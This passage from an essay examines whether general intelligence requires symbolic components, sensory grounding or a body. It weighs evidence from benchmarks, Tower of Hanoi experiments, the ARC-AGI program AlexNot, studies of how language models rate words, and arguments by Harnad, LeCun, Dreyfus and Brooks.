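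People also have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone defined "triangle" so that two of its corners could be the same point, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi makes this point about the ten results but adds that they looked good so far. Reading a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof, so Lean still saves mathematicians most of the work.

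A system can also check its work without formal symbols. OpenAI released the prompt for another of its proofs, and Scientific American describes it as mostly scaffolding to get the model to put in enough effort. The prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. Having several agents communicate is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references, so this setup adds a form of checking to the harness.

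### Marcus's case for hybrids

In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked, Marcus declared that he and other advocates of neurosymbolic AI had been right all along. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 deep. He argues that Anthropic used classical symbolic AI where it needed reliability. He also counts any model that calls code as a hybrid, since the code performs an important part of the task.

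He has a good example of why a network might need this help. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

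In 2025, researchers at Apple found that language models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs but failed with more. The puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. A program a few lines long gets every move right, however many discs there are. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, takes the models' failure as evidence that they can't replace conventional algorithms.

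Marcus is right that these systems contain symbolic components. A score from a model that can run Python is no evidence that a system can do without symbolic components, even if the model's neural network has none. The argument from success therefore depends on which tools were switched on, and benchmark reports don't always make this obvious.

He also claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, but the source code can't show this. Almost all software is full of if-then rules, including software that nobody would call intelligent. To find out what the symbolic part contributes, someone would have to change the model and the software around it one at a time.

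Results from other systems suggest that both the model and the tools or harness around it matter. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam alone and 38.6% with tools. But those tools could include web search as well as running code, so we can't credit the whole 13.2-point gain to symbolic components. On ARC-AGI-3, switching to a better harness and switching to a better model each raised scores by a wide margin. Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* argues against the view that "scaling is all you need". These results support that argument, but they don't show that scaling has stopped mattering.

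The main reply to Marcus is that the network learned to write the programs and decide when to run them. A Python interpreter runs whatever program it is given, good or bad. If a model solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program, the network came up with the solution and the interpreter only carried it out. Giving GPT-2 an interpreter would presumably have helped very little.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a well-known critic of adding symbols by hand. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human ideas about how to think. *Scientific American* quotes his view that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, considers neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible"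 with the way networks learn.

Sutton's objection doesn't cover most of the symbolic components Marcus counts. Brooker (2025) points out that Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think", and that a system that writes and runs code doesn't do this. Running code gives the model a more reliable way to calculate, as a calculator does for a mathematician, without telling it how to solve the problem. Sutton's objection applies better to the if-then rules in Claude Code, which fix in advance how the agent should behave in many situations.

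In 2022, Pinker described the engineering choice as scaling up networks or adding different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a way to reason with propositions. He admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had already proved wrong. Developers then kept improving the networks and also gave them search engines, files and code interpreters, so the success of the resulting systems can't show which side of the 2022 debate was right.

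### Symbols that a network learns

Researchers can also look for symbols inside the network. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, assumes that explaining human thought requires some kind of symbolic structure. Everyone in the debate accepts that a network *can* implement such structure, so the open question is whether networks learn to do so without help from their designers.

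Her laboratory trained networks to classify pictures of shapes under invented names such as "dax". The right name depended on the shape, the layout and the style of the outline. The networks learned separate representations for these three features without being given that rule. A network represented a circle the same way whatever the picture's name, and the team could remove the information about shape without disturbing the information about layout. A programmer solving the same task with explicit symbols would have wanted both properties.

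Language models have similar structure. Researchers have recovered grammatical parse trees from their internal activity and found units that track tense or gender. Pavlick also reviews stronger evidence from experiments that change this activity and observe the effects. In one case, researchers made a model treat a noun as a verb. In another, they changed the stored fact about Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his achievements changed to match.

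These interventions matter because a network can contain information that it doesn't use, as HRM apparently did when solving Sudokus. Finding a parse tree inside a language model would prove little if the model didn't use it.

Pavlick cautions that most of this evidence concerns the pieces, such as concepts and grammatical roles. Much less of it addresses whether networks manipulate those pieces by general rules, which is what makes a system symbolic in Newell and Simon's sense. Networks also often mix concepts together, and the methods for studying them were new in 2023. She thought the debate about language models and the human mind was still "anybody's game".

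Researchers haven't agreed on how clean a learned structure has to be to count as a symbol. A network that handles "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" with the same representations 99% of the time might count as a symbol system with occasional errors, or as a statistical system that behaves much like one. Pavlick argues that the difference matters only if the two descriptions predict different behaviour, which researchers can then test. That seems right, and it means that a benchmark can't distinguish the two descriptions if both predict a pass.

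### A program with no network

AlexNot, a 2026 program, tests the reverse of the usual argument by leaving out the neural network. Case and Danger built it for the ARC-AGI puzzles and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. For each puzzle, it searches for a short program that turns the input grids into the output grids. The search is evolutionary. It changes candidate programs and keeps the better ones, favoring those that explain the examples simply. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide where it searches first.

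AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Its cost per task was less than 1/5,000 of the $0.20 that ARC Prize lists for its 2025 competition. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the competition. The scores come from different sets of tasks.

| System | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
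| NVARC | 24.0% | Private |
| the ARChitects | 16.5% | Private |
| MindsAI | 12.6% | Private |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public evaluation |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Competition leaderboard |

AlexNot's score is clearly below those of the 2025 top two, although Case and Danger describe it as level with the top three. It is close only to the score of MindsAI, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as a heavily engineered system that trains its network further at test time. The comparison also somewhat favors AlexNot, because its developers could study the public tasks, while nobody outside the Foundation could study the private ones.

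If the combined system really beat NVARC alone, AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that the network missed. We can't get the margin from the table, because the 24.0% and the 31.53% come from different tasks. The proper ablation would be to run NVARC alone on the leaderboard tasks.

AlexNot shows that a system doesn't need a neural network, or any training on internet text, to solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is better evidence than the brute-force results on ARC-AGI-1, because when the Foundation made ARC-AGI-2, it removed puzzles that brute force could solve. But AlexNot scored 13.33%, far below the 91.25% that won the 2026 competition, and its hand-written pattern-matchers contain a good deal of human insight into the puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic reasoning can be cheap and easy to inspect, and they recommend combining it with neural networks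 rather than returning to purely symbolic AI.

### Built-in, borrowed and learned symbols

Two benchmark results count against the claim that the architecture needs a symbolic component, although its defenders had good reason to expect both tests to support it. A standard transformer got the "jump" commands right once its training changed, and two models reached Olympiad gold by reasoning in ordinary language. Neither result covers general intelligence, and the SCAN length test shows that a network can look systematic on examples like those it trained on and still fail on slightly longer ones.

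Tools are harder to judge because the strongest systems usually have them. The 2025 Olympiad is useful evidence because OpenAI's model worked without tools. Later successes by agents that can run code show what a network and its tools can do together. Even if no task requires tools in principle, some tasks may require them when resources are limited. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. A network could write them all out in text, but if it made an error in one of every thousand moves, it would almost never finish correctly, since 0.999^32,767 is about 6 × 10^−15.

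No benchmark has refuted the claim that an intelligent system must have symbols somewhere, whether built in or learned. Newell and Simon's wording and Fodor and Pylyshyn's concession both allow this version of the claim. To refute it, researchers would need a generally intelligent system and a good enough understanding of its internal workings to show that nothing in it functions as a symbol. They would also need to account for its training data, because language models learn from text, program code and mathematical proofs, which people have already written in symbols.

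## Checking that the training data did not supply the ingredient, with sensory grounding as the case

Language models learn mostly from text written by people who could see, hear and touch, so a model with no camera or microphone may depend heavily on human perception. The searchless chess networks raised the same problem, because they learned from the choices of an engine that did search. Sensory grounding is harder to check than search, because nobody has a large body of text written by people who never perceived anything.

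### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. You could keep looking up the words in each definition without ever learning what any of them refers to. Harnad's answer was that a system has to ground its symbols from the bottom up, in what it senses, according to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026).

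Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps into it. The octopus knows no English but is good at spotting patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It copes with small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how she can defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and has nothing useful to suggest.

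The story runs together two claims:

- Text alone cannot give a system meaning.
- A system trained only on text will fail certain tests, such as giving useful advice about a bear.

The second claim is a prediction, so a single text-trained system that passes a test refutes it for that test. No score can refute the first claim directly, because its defenders can say that the system passed without meaning anything by its answers.

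Harnad now defends the first claim without relying on the second. In *Language writ large* (2025), he accepts that ChatGPT's answers are often indistinguishable from a person's but maintains that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints built into human language that show up at large scale.

The bear example turned out to be a poor prediction, since any leading chatbot will give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller's octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot has read a large part of the internet, including a lot of advice about bears. The chatbot's success shows that the text contained the answer, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot knows what a bear is.

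### LeCun's table

LeCun made a claim of the second kind on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He did not think anyone could train a machine to be intelligent purely from text, because text contains so little of what we need to know about the world. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, which is obvious to everybody. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, concluding that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

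That prediction failed quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily do this sort of reasoning a year later. GPT-4 had also trained on images, so a strict defender of LeCun could discount that result. But users also reported correct answers from the original ChatGPT, whose model, GPT-3.5, had trained only on text.

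LeCun was probably wrong about what text contains. Few writers say that a cup moves with the table under it, but many describe spilled drinks and jolted furniture, and physics textbooks explain friction. His example is also no longer a clean test, because transcripts of the interview are on the web and may be in the training data of later models.

LeCun's general argument doesn't depend on the table. Later, in a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared the data a child takes in through the eyes with the data in text. He said the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, or about 10^15 bytes by the age of four. He estimated the text at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By these figures, a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as the text contains.

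LeCun's figure for the child's visual input is uncertain. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of roughly 10^7 bits per second for one human retina, or about 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes. That is an eighth of LeCun's figure and reduces the child's advantage from 50 times to about 6. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much a learner gets from the data, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, while a writer has already chosen what is worth mentioning.

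In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in 2026, LeCun said he believes that "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

### GPT-4 without vision

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 appears to include a direct test of whether vision matters. It gives exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision, and for the older GPT-3.5.

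| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4, no vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers (out of 400) | 298 | 298 | 213 |
| LSAT, for law school (out of 180) | 163 | 161 | 149 |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school (out of 170) | 169 | 165 | 154 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 | 147 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 | 36 |

Vision seems to have made little difference to GPT-4's exam results, and GPT-4 did better on the mathematics contest without it. This suggests but does not establish that a model can do nearly everything in these exams without grounding in images.

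Going by OpenAI's report, the text-only test of GPT-4 removed pictures only from the exam questions, replacing each with a tag containing a meaningless file name. The report does not describe a second model trained without pictures. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that the available information indicates OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 on both text and images. A sighted person who takes an oral exam blindfolded has still spent a lifetime seeing. The scores therefore show how much GPT-4 needed the pictures in these exams, but very little about what it had learned from pictures during training.

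Small gaps in the table may not mean much either, since the two versions differed by four points even on GRE Verbal, which has no pictures.

### How models rate words

Xu and colleagues tested grounding more directly, by asking models about the senses. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared the ratings with those from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine, did not concern a particular sense or part of the body. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

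People disagree about such questions, so the fair standard for a model is how closely one person's ratings resemble another's. The table counts the features for which Xu and colleagues found no credible evidence that a model's ratings resembled a person's less closely than another person's ratings did.

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
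| General features (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory features (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement features (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of the human standard on every feature that involved the senses or the body. Xu and colleagues conclude that some aspects of concepts may not need the senses, but that the rest seem to require considerable sensory and bodily input.

They also looked for an effect of image training. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the ratings improved more on features that people associate strongly with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. From PaLM to Gemini, it accounted for about 26%. This pattern is better evidence than a higher overall score, because a larger model might improve on every feature, whereas image training should help most with visual ones.

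The comparison is still far from an ablation, since the models in each pair also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of the similarity between two people, in standard deviations. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short by 2.79 and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Pictures have no flavour, so most of this improvement probably came from something other than training on images, such as a larger model, more text or more human feedback. Gemini had also trained on images, and it fell short by 5.03. Whatever improved GPT-4's ratings for taste may have improved its ratings for vision too.

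### Closing the gap with numbers

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, closed much of the gap without giving a model any new sensory input. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a little further on people's ratings of words. They then measured how closely the model's arrangement of 1,572 English words by sensory and bodily features matched the human one. The extra training raised the score from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is perfect agreement.

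The ratings may have supplied the missing ingredient. Each rating is a person's report of an experience, reduced to a number, so the model received a summary of human perception. Alternatively, the model may already have had most of the knowledge from its earlier training and only learned how to express it on the researchers' scale.

Some of the results favour the second explanation. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also raised the score for movement features from 0.105 to 0.345, which would be surprising if the ratings were the model's only source of information. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings hardly improved. So the model seems to have learned partly how to do the rating task, not only something general about smell or touch.

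GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before the extra training its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Training on images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like ratings, even for vision.

### Adding pictures to a text model

A cleaner way to test the effect of images is to train a copy of a finished text model on images and compare it with the original. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several such pairs in a comparison of 30 models. The researchers wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another which way the opening of a 7 faces after an eighth of a turn. The questions contain no pictures, so both kinds of model can answer them.

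| Text-only model | Score | Version trained on images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.89% |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. But the image-trained version scored higher in all four pairs, so the results are at least as consistent with a small benefit as with none.

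People scored 86% overall, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. Almost all of the gap came from the visual questions, on which people scored 85.2% and the best model, Qwen-Max, scored 61.05%. Yang and colleagues class Qwen-Max as text-only. On sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.63% and people scored 88%. So the models did worst on vision, the one sense that many of them had trained on, and best on senses for which most had received no sensory input.

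This is the opposite of what a simple grounding theory predicts. The likely reason is that many of the visual questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out the result of folding or rotating a shape, while the taste questions mostly compare familiar foods. Yang and colleagues also attribute the weakness to spatial reasoning, not missing facts. Poor reasoning could therefore produce low scores on these questions whether or not a model lacks grounding. The models they tested are also old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current text-trained systems could do.

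Their other test checked whether the models' internal representations placed a sensory word closer to its synonym or its opposite. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest, at 72.21%. Many errors came from spelling and word frequency. For example, models tended to place "sugarless" nearer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", a mistake that has more to do with spelling than with never having tasted sugar.

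These pairs test only one way of supplying grounding, by adding captioned still images to a model that has already learned from text. Yang and colleagues suggest that such training captures mainly surface features. Models also don't always use the images they get. Xie and Alanwar tested six models that take both images and text on questions where the two disagreed, and many of the answers copied the text. If a model ignores its images, comparing it with a text-only model reveals little about vision.

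### The Grounding Gap

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) studies abstract words such as "justice", which don't refer to any single thing people can see or touch. Some psychologists think people still understand these words through experience, such as the feeling of awe in the case of "art". In earlier experiments, people listed whatever came to mind for each word, and researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association.

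Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with 21 models. In the first, each model listed four things for each of 293 words, ten times. They then calculated how well the mix of categories for each word matched the human mix.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what comes to mind, first experiment | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing what comes to mind, second experiment | 0.37 | 0.92 |
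| Rating words on 14 named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and many fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger models did not reliably answer more like people. But in the rating task, where the question named the dimension (such as how strongly a word relates to taste or emotion), the models did much better, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

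So the models encoded much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to missing senses alone. Part of the gap may come from how developers train chatbots to answer. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without this later training were moderately closer to people. The models also resembled one another much more than people, so the 21 results amount to far fewer than 21 independent failures.

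The inference from these results to general intelligence is also weak. People who think of justice may picture a courtroom or remember being cheated at cards, but a system that first thought of "law" and "fairness" might reason about justice just as well. The inference needs a reason why any generally intelligent system must share human associations, and the experiments don't provide one.

### Why clean pairs have become rare

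To find out what images contribute, we would need two models with the same design, text and compute, only one of which had also trained on images. Chlapanis and colleagues say this test is impossible with current frontier models, which train on several kinds of data from the start and have no text-only versions. Developers have little reason to make them, since customers want models that can read charts and photographs.

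The closest pairs that Chlapanis and colleagues could find were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and their image-trained counterparts, Qwen3-VL. On the rating task, the text-only model was closer to people at both sizes, by 0.703 to 0.517 for the larger and 0.507 to 0.457 for the smaller. Other differences between the models probably produced this result, rather than image training making their concepts less human. Chlapanis and colleagues warn that the models may also differ in their training data, objectives and later training, and they treat the comparison as only suggestive.

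Commenting on Xu's study in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) call language models a powerful tool for separating how language shapes concepts from how the senses do. This works only if researchers know what each model was trained on, and for most leading models they don't.

The label "text-only" is becoming less reliable because developers now train many models partly on text that other models wrote. If an image-trained model wrote some of that text, a model that has never processed a picture can still learn from the first model's descriptions of pictures.

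### People blind from birth

People blind from birth are generally intelligent, so sight can't be necessary for general intelligence. This is a better counterexample than any benchmark score, because nobody doubts that these people understand what they say. It also weakens LeCun's byte comparison, since nearly all of the child's 10^15 bytes came through the eyes. By older estimates that Xie and Alanwar quote, touch delivers about a tenth as much data as vision, and hearing about a hundredth.

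Studies of blind people also help show what language can teach someone about a sense they lack. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

Colour was the exception, even though sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and her co-authors concluded that blind people work out much of what they know from an animal's kind and habitat. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur. Colour is harder to infer, since bears can be black, brown or white.

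People born with limited vision can do better on other tests of colour knowledge. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which such people represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Someone can know that orange is closer to red than to blue without knowing the colour of a particular animal.

A text-only language model lacks sight, as a blind person does, but it also lacks every other sense. As Yang and colleagues point out, blind people can touch and hear, so they have grounding for a great many words and can build on it. Their abilities show that a person can do without sight, but not that a system can do without any senses. A language model reads far more than any person does, which may make up for part of the difference, but we can't learn how much from any human case.

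### Whether text passes grounding on

One reply to Harnad is that text already has the grounding he asks for. A travel writer who describes a market has seen, heard and smelled it, and the description keeps some traces of that experience. A model that learns from millions of such descriptions may get some grounding from the writers' experience.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found evidence for part of this. They compared a text-only Qwen3 model with a vision model that had trained only on images. The language model read 1,024 captions, and the vision model processed the pictures that went with them. For each item, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the k other items that the model represents most similarly, and calculated

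alignment = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Alignment would be 1 if the models organised the items in exactly the same way. When the language model was prompted to imagine seeing what the caption described and then wrote a continuation, its alignment with the vision model rose. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene brought it closer to a model trained on sounds. Larger language models aligned better. Replacing the sensory words in the continuations with neutral ones lowered alignment, as did adding random visual words to the captions.

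A text-only model had therefore learned something about how scenes resemble one another visually. But asking it to imagine the scene raised its accuracy on questions about images only slightly, from 64.78% to 67.14%. The model knew the images only through captions, and each caption described a particular picture, so it also had some help from a viewer during the test.

Xie and Alanwar compare a language to a shared codebook, in which each word is an index to an entry that speakers fill in from experience. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations between them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine. The entries' content comes from the senses, and a model without senses can only infer it from neighbouring entries.

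Philosophers disagree about whether anything important is then missing. According to Xie and Alanwar, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, in which case text could supply much of it. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy reply that models trained on word patterns can match human similarity judgments but lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry.

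If grounding inherited from human-written text counts, no existing language model refutes the claim that general intelligence needs grounding, because they all learned from people who had it. The claim also matters much less in practice, because engineers can meet the requirement by training a model on text. If inherited grounding doesn't count, the successes of text-only models are evidence against the claim. A critic using the claim therefore has to say which kind of grounding it requires before looking at the scores. Otherwise, the critic can attribute every failure to missing grounding and every success to grounding inherited from the text.

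### Reference without a body

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply differently in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several things that people call grounding and argue that the one that matters here is reference, which makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing in the world. On the theories they use, a state refers to a thing if it has the right causal connection to that thing and learning or evolution has given it the function of tracking it.

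Neither condition mentions a body or sense organs. Text about Paris exists partly because Paris does, so a model trained on it has an indirect causal connection to the city. When developers reward the model for accurate answers about Paris, they give its internal states the function of representing Paris accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this connection and function can be enough for reference. They also think neither training on images nor having a body guarantees it.

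Someone who holds Harnad's view can answer that the people who wrote the text and rated the answers had senses, so the system still relied on sensory grounding indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because people also rely on others for grounding. Most people who talk about quarks have never detected one, and their words refer to quarks thanks to physicists who have. The disagreement is about whether *every* word in a system can depend on other people like this. No human speaker depends on others for every word, so human cases can't resolve it.

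### What could settle it

Pavlick suggests treating the question as an empirical one. She grants that informed people disagree about the role grounding plays even in human concepts, so its absence doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind. Researchers can compare how an ungrounded model and a grounded one represent the same concepts. If they find no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand. If they do find a difference, the two models can't be equally good accounts of the human mind, and new data from people should show which is better.

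The studies of word ratings are early attempts at this, and they found differences. But Pavlick's test requires two models that differ only in grounding, and researchers no longer have such a pair at the frontier. It also measures which model is more like a person. A machine could represent smells differently from people and still be generally intelligent, so the result would bear more on psychology than on what machines need.

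Many people who share Harnad's view would reject the test. They think behaviour can't settle questions of meaning, because a system could give all the right answers by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. To them, finding no difference between the two models would show only that the imitation was good. This position is consistent, but it means scores can't count for or against it. If its defenders also cite a language model's mistakes about the physical world as proof that it lacks meaning, they are treating behaviour as evidence only when the model fails.

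Whether this kind of meaning is necessary for general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined. OpenAI and Hendrycks and colleagues define it by what a system can do, so an ingredient that makes no difference to behaviour can't be necessary. Someone who defines general intelligence to include understanding in Harnad's sense can still claim that this kind of meaning is necessary, but will have to defend that definition with philosophical arguments, since no benchmark measures whether a system has such understanding.

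## Checking that the tests cover what the ingredient is for, with embodiment as the case

GPT-4 got the same bar exam score with and without the pictures, but the bar exam hardly uses pictures, so the result can't show that vision is dispensable. A test can show that a system does well without an ingredient only if the test contains tasks that the ingredient is supposed to help with. A test's coverage is the extent to which it contains such tasks.

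Coverage is a serious problem for arguments about embodiment, because most well-known AI benchmarks consist of written questions or tasks on a screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes narrow cognition, which is central processing considered apart from the senses and muscles, from broad cognition, which includes perceiving and moving. A score on Humanity's Last Exam is evidence about narrow cognition. People who think intelligence needs a body usually mean broad cognition, or think that narrow cognition depends on it.

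A test can also be biased against systems without bodies. If every task consists of moving physical objects, these systems are certain to fail because they can't attempt the tasks. The most useful tests are ones that systems with and without bodies can both attempt, and on which a body should help if the defenders of embodiment are right.

### What a body is for

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the classic argument for embodiment in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He started from the fact that people don't recognise things by checking off lists of features. The same hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk is briefly disoriented and tastes neither. In both cases, an expectation about the whole situation gives the details their meaning.

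Dreyfus argued that such expectations are a kind of bodily readiness to move and handle things, which a computer following explicit rules on definite data couldn't have, even with wheels and arms. He also suggested that "higher" abilities such as logic might derive from these "lower" bodily ones. If so, AI researchers were wrong to start with the higher ones.

One of his examples was a machine that could type out whatever anyone said to it. He thought further progress towards one was unlikely, but most phones can now do this. This counts heavily against the claim that recognising speech takes a body. It counts less against his objection to explicit rules, since modern speech recognisers learned from huge numbers of recordings and use context much as he said people do.

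Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a mechanical arm under computer control couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against human players. But Dreyfus did not rest his case on failures like these. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, he granted that a catalogue of AI's failures doesn't prove intelligent machines impossible. He thought optimists still had to explain how a computer could either do without the human context or have it programmed in.

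The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots based on a similar view. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He thought a robot should keep looking at the world instead of maintaining a detailed internal description of it. His robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans, although its behaviour modules never communicated with one another internally. One module drove Herbert up to a can. Another began moving the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

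When people at his talks objected that his methods couldn't scale up to some task, Brooks replied that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This point about what tests cover also applies to his own robots, since collecting cans is a poor test of whether the same methods would ever produce algebra. Brooks acknowledged this, writing that traditional AI showed sophisticated reasoning in simple worlds, that his robots did simple things in messy ones, and that both sides hoped their results would generalise.

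He based his optimism on evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language and reason must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and react. But the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to how hard they are to engineer. AI has mostly developed in the opposite order. Systems without bodies were settling open problems in mathematics by 2026, while robots still struggled with housework.

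*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI *research*. It proposes software environments such as operating systems and databases as a cheaper place to build complete agents. This proposal has held up well, because today's agents do much of their work in such environments. However, researchers might do without robots for decades and still need them to reach general intelligence.

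### A Turing test for beavers

In the ordinary Turing test the judge sees only typed conversation, so the test covers almost nothing that a body does. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. They suggest starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates.

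This is a sensible response to poor coverage and a good way to measure progress in robotics. In 2023 no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young, and no conversation would have revealed that.

The test provides little evidence, though, that general intelligence needs a body. Every entrant has a body, real or simulated, so the test can't compare systems with bodies to systems without them. The link between passing the test and having general intelligence is also doubtful. No human could pass as a beaver, and a perfect artificial beaver would presumably be no better than a real one at learning to read.

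Zador and colleagues fill this gap by predicting that matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals would take much more work than the remaining step to human-level intelligence. If someone builds a convincing artificial mouse and it soon leads to a machine that can learn anything a person can, that would strongly support the prediction. So far, nobody has tested it.

### The argument from known intelligences

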